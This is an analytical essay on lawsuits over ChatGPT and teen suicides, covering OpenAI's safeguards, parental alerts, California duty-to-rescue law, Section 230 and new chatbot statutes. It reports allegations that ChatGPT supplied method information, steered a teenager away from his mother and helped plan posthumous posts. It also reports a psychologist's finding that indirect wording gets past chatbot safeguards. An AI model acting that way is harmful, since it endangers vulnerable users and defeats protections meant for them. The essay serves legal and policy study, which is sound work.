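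OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that the chatbot "may" suggest it to a distressed user who is typing. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside also wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who believe they are a burden to others.

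The evidence on parental alerts is weaker. BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* describes reports of late or failed alerts and a test with a fake account. BrightCanary sells its own monitoring service to parents, so it benefits if they distrust OpenAI's alerts. BrightCanary also writes that OpenAI relies only on the age users give, which suggests its criticisms predate age prediction.

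The psychologist Johanna Löchner told DW that it took only a few tests to get around chatbots' safeguards by wording questions more indirectly. Safety summaries might catch some of these attempts, but only if the user had shown warning signs earlier.

None of these checks measures how often an alert arrives when it should. Researchers could measure this by running scripted crises through many linked test accounts. The results would be better evidence about the parental controls than any of OpenAI's published scores for replies.

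### Keeping the conversation open

OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and a form of age checking, both of which the Raines asked the court to order, but not the rule they requested that would end a conversation. The family also wanted quarterly audits by an independent monitor, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*. From the plaintiffs' point of view, the other changes are cosmetic without a rule that ends conversations, because the chatbot can keep talking to someone in a crisis. Families also object to safeguards that users have to find and switch on. In June 2026, Kristie Carrier's lawsuit asked for safeguards by default, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026).

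eWeek reported the argument that a chatbot should continue the conversation and point users to a helpline, because they find an abrupt end jarring. The concern is reasonable, since someone who loses the chat also loses its prompts to seek help and can open another chat or another chatbot within seconds. But it does not justify continuing exactly as before. ChatGPT could keep the chat open, discuss only immediate safety, and keep a crisis line on the screen.

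OpenAI can cut off access to ChatGPT. It bans users who plan violence, and parents can set quiet hours during which a teenager cannot use ChatGPT at all. It has chosen not to create a similar stop for self-harm. The company grades replies against its own idea of a good answer, and its published example of a reply to a frightened user includes the words "Let's keep talking," so its test scores cannot show whether that choice is right.

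A newer lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are still insufficient. Tech Justice Law announced the suit on 16 October 2026 on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide that April. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. It also allegedly helped him on 22 April when he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

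If those allegations are accurate, they are stronger evidence against OpenAI's current safeguards than anything in the Raine case, because by then the company had retrained its default model, offered parental alerts for almost seven months and begun predicting users' ages. Safety summaries were introduced three weeks too late to help him, and Trusted Contact would have excluded him because he was a minor. The parental alerts could have helped only if his account was linked to a parent's, and his father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had seen no reason to worry.

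## Whether detecting a crisis creates a duty to act

In California, knowing that someone is in danger does not by itself oblige a stranger to help. If OpenAI had merely observed Adam's crisis through its moderation classifier, the law would probably not have required it to act. The Raines have a better case because they allege that ChatGPT also made the danger worse, and a company must take reasonable care not to cause harm it can foresee. On that argument, the flags are evidence of what OpenAI could foresee.

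To win their negligence claim, the parents have to show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty, that it knew or should have known of the danger, that it failed to act reasonably, and that acting would probably have prevented his death.

### The duty

Edelson PC pleads that OpenAI owed all foreseeable users reasonable care in designing ChatGPT. Product makers ordinarily owe that duty, whether or not they monitor anyone. The claim that OpenAI should have alerted somebody is harder to establish, because courts treat failing to rescue a person differently from harming one. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who did not create a danger generally has a duty to protect people from it only if a special relationship exists.

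The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person.

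Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California Court of Appeal declined to extend this duty to suicide. A psychiatrist had noted that his patient was at risk of suicide, and after she died, her parents argued that he should have warned them. The judges thought confidentiality mattered more than a warning when the patient threatened only herself. They accepted that a psychiatrist could be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, but the parents had sued too late on that basis.

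*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is the hardest precedent for the Raines. Pastors had counselled a 24-year-old man who had already attempted suicide and later killed himself. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional, and that knowing about a danger is not enough to create a special relationship.

ChatGPT resembles the pastors in *Nally* more than the psychiatrist, since it holds no licence and OpenAI does not sell it as treatment. But the court in that case was reluctant to impose a duty on people who offer voluntary, non-commercial help, and OpenAI runs a business. Adam was also a minor. The Raines can avoid the precedent if they prove that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and steered him away from his mother, because a defendant that increases a danger cannot claim to be a bystander.

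*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, adds a claim of negligent undertaking, which requires anyone who volunteers to protect another person to do it carefully. Carelessness creates liability only if it increases the risk or someone relies on the protection. The doctrine offers the Raines little help because they did not know about any flags and so could not have relied on them. It would help a family that linked accounts and expected an alert that never came. By offering alerts, OpenAI may have taken on a duty it did not have when Adam died.

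### An unread score as knowledge

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. It is much less settled whether a company also knows a number that its software recorded and nobody read. Edelson PC pleads that OpenAI had "actual knowledge of specific dangers" through its moderation systems, user analytics and safety team. But the firm makes that allegation in its failure-to-warn claim, which concerns the dangers of ChatGPT in general and does not require anyone to have known about Adam.

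For negligence, it is enough that OpenAI *should* have known of the danger, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody saw the flags. The 377 flags on one account are not weak evidence, even if a single flag would be. If the family's lawyers calculated the scores after Adam's death, the family would have to argue instead that OpenAI had a detection tool and failed to use it.

Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which the Raines also seek. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved. A score that no one read cannot meet these requirements, but evidence that executives knew the safeguards were failing might.

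In a separate lawsuit, Paul Hebert alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. If employees received those messages, a court would not have to decide whether detection by software counts as the company's knowledge.

### Reasonable care and causation

Edelson PC argues that a reasonable company would have kept a rule that stopped conversations about suicide, or built in "automatic shutdowns and referrals to real help". OpenAI can reply that automatic action also affects people who are in no danger, and that an abrupt shutdown might harm people at risk.

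The Raines cannot use the alerts OpenAI added later to prove negligence. California's Evidence Code bars this use of later safety improvements so that companies are not afraid to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the bar does not apply to strict liability, so the Raines could tell a jury about the new safeguards more easily if their strict product liability claims survive.

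Causation may be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI points to the risk factors Adam had before he used ChatGPT. California courts have also sometimes treated a suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link to earlier negligence, particularly when the person understood and could control what they were doing. The exceptions include cases where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, so whether OpenAI had such a duty also affects causation.

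The parents reply that adequate warnings would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used the company's companion chatbot, a federal judge let a similar allegation proceed without requiring proof at that stage (Rinkerman, 2026, *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?*).

There is good evidence that people who survive a crisis often survive in the long term. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most people who had harmed themselves did not later die by suicide, although the proportion who did rose above 5% after nine years. An alert in March could therefore plausibly have saved Adam, but the review does not establish that his parents could have kept him safe.

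### OpenAI's legal defences

OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which includes misuse and "unforeseeable use". The claim of unforeseeable use is difficult to sustain because OpenAI had written rules for conversations with suicidal users, so it plainly foresaw them. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and a user's own fault usually reduces damages instead of defeating the claim.

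Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content someone else provided. It fits ChatGPT's replies poorly because OpenAI's own model generates them, though it fits the flags a little better because the flagged messages may include Adam's own words. But a duty to alert a parent would not require OpenAI to remove or edit anything he wrote. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed a failure-to-warn claim against a website on similar reasoning.

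California's social media cases support the same conclusion. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024) explains that the judge let a negligence claim proceed because several of its theories fell outside Section 230. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that she rejected the Section 230 defence again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. Companies that lose this argument can still contest duty, injury and causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

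OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", which would take it outside strict product liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes how courts have split on this question. One California judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Facebook because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined social media features one by one. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design. She was also not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review those rulings.

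OpenAI would still be subject to negligence law if it won this argument, because that law also covers services. But the Raines might have to rewrite their two negligence claims, which they framed around a defective product.

### Where the cases stand

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought twelve cases into a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. This California procedure puts similar lawsuits from different courts before one judge. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over and stopped further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

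In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). He approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, and The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. There is no public sign yet of a trial date or a ruling on OpenAI's main defences.

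A federal court could decide this question first. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The federal case concerns his suicide and a state case concerns his mother's death, so courts may consider both a duty to the user and a duty to third parties based on the same user's chats.

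*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. This claim avoids the question of a duty to rescue, since a company can be liable for a false promise even if it has no duty to protect anyone.

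### Comparison with violence cases

California's rule is clearer for threats against other people, which *Tarasoff* covers, but it applies to therapists, not software companies. A later statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

OpenAI faces a suit in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Rinkerman, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had no proper way to escalate dangerous conversations to a person. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Raine*, the argument that OpenAI could not have known would be much weaker, because Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about his intentions repeatedly, but the argument that it had no duty to warn would be stronger because of *Bellah*.

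In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's account over violent content. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for reporting and said that it would have referred the account under the new ones. Because people had read the chats, the decision not to call the police could not be blamed on a score that no one had read, and the debate moved to how certain a company should be before it calls them.

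In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended after his former girlfriend sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She had identified both the user and the danger, which made the order far easier to justify than a general duty to act on every flag.

### What the statutes require

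California and New York have passed laws that require some chatbot operators to respond to suicidal users. Neither was in force when Adam died.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI designed to simulate a sustained human relationship |
| Main exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity | Similar business and productivity tools |
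| Required protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal expressions and refer users to crisis services |
| Reporting | Annual report to the state from July 2027 | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

ChatGPT probably falls under the California law because people use it for companionship as well as work. OpenAI could more easily argue that New York's law doesn't cover ChatGPT, since that law's wording focuses on what the product is designed to do.

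Neither state requires a company to end a chat, have a person review it, or tell a parent. A chatbot that repeatedly showed Adam a crisis line would have met the referral requirement in both. California's separate duty to prevent suicide content is more demanding and closer to the Raines' main complaint. The state's annual reports will include the number of crisis referrals, but not how often anyone followed one.

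Another California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation in other ways.

### How many alerts would be wrong

Whether it is reasonable to act on a flag depends partly on how often the flag is wrong. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.8 million people. The table compares two hypothetical classifiers that judge each user once a week.

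| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk users caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other users wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.05% |
| Correct alerts | 1.62 million | 1.08 million |
| False alerts | 12 million | 0.6 million |
| Alerts that are correct | 12% | 64% |
| At-risk users missed | 180,000 | 720,000 |

At the lower threshold there are more than seven false alerts for every correct one. That error rate is acceptable for a crisis-line message but a poor basis for sending the police. For the visits to do more good than harm overall, each justified visit would have to do over seven times as much good as a mistaken visit does harm.

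If reviewers spent five minutes on each alert and worked 40 hours a week, human review would require about 28,000 people at the lower threshold and about 3,500 at the higher one. A sensible system would use both thresholds, showing users a crisis line at the lower one and sending alerts to reviewers at the higher one. Of the 720,000 people the higher threshold misses, 540,000 would still see the crisis line.

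### Evidence on each intervention

Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. This supports OpenAI's decision not to refuse the subject altogether. But the questions came from researchers and clinicians, so the studies don't show that it is safe to discuss suicide for months with a chatbot that allegedly also supplied information about methods.

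No trial seems to have compared ending a chatbot conversation with continuing it. Ending the conversation stops further harmful replies, so it is most attractive when the chatbot is failing. Transferring the user to a trained person would make the ending less abrupt, but only if someone is available.

Human reviewers can recognise a song lyric, a novel or a joke, but they will be much worse at predicting who will die. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro et al., 2017) analysed 365 studies and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance. Review at scale is at least possible, since Facebook has combined automated detection with human review since 2017. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that emergency workers had reached about 3,500 people in a year, but outsiders cannot tell how well the system worked without knowing how many of those people were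 in danger.

The case for telling parents is stronger. *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* (Jones, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) found that half of the parents of teenagers who had thought about killing themselves did not know. Involving adults may also save lives. In a trial with 448 teenagers who had been in hospital for suicide risk, some chose adults whom the researchers then trained and supported. Over the next 11 to 14 years, 2 teenagers in that group died of any cause, compared with 13 in the comparison group (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019). The numbers are small, and a brief alert from OpenAI offers much less than trained support. An alert could also endanger a teenager whose parents are abusive, so reviewers need the option of contacting someone else.

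Police can reach a person within minutes when nobody else can, but they can also frighten or injure someone, and a visit can lead to involuntary hospital treatment. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) found that in one Pennsylvania county, such treatment nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months for patients about whom doctors might reasonably disagree. This is a strong reason not to send the police on the basis of a self-harm score, but the finding does not apply to someone who is already attempting suicide, for whom calling emergency services is clearly right.

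### Privacy and the incentive not to look

People may write less honestly if they know that someone could read their chats. In a study of 562 teenagers by Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), doctors' promises of confidentiality raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 47%. If a chatbot alerts parents too readily, teenagers could therefore reveal fewer of the warning signs needed to detect a crisis. Companies can limit the damage by explaining the alert rules in advance and sharing only what a parent needs to know. The loss of privacy is also easier to justify after months of warning signs than after one ambiguous message.

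Holding companies liable for what they know could also reward them for not looking. American law, for example, requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. In 2023 Facebook filed about 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267. The two companies' services differ greatly, and so did their efforts to detect the material.

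Negligence law reduces this incentive because liability can depend on what a company should have known. New York removes part of it by requiring operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect crises. Companies are still tempted to do no more than show a phone number when they detect one. Legislators could counter this by requiring human review of repeated, high-scoring flags and protecting companies that act on them carefully and in good faith, even if the alarm is false.
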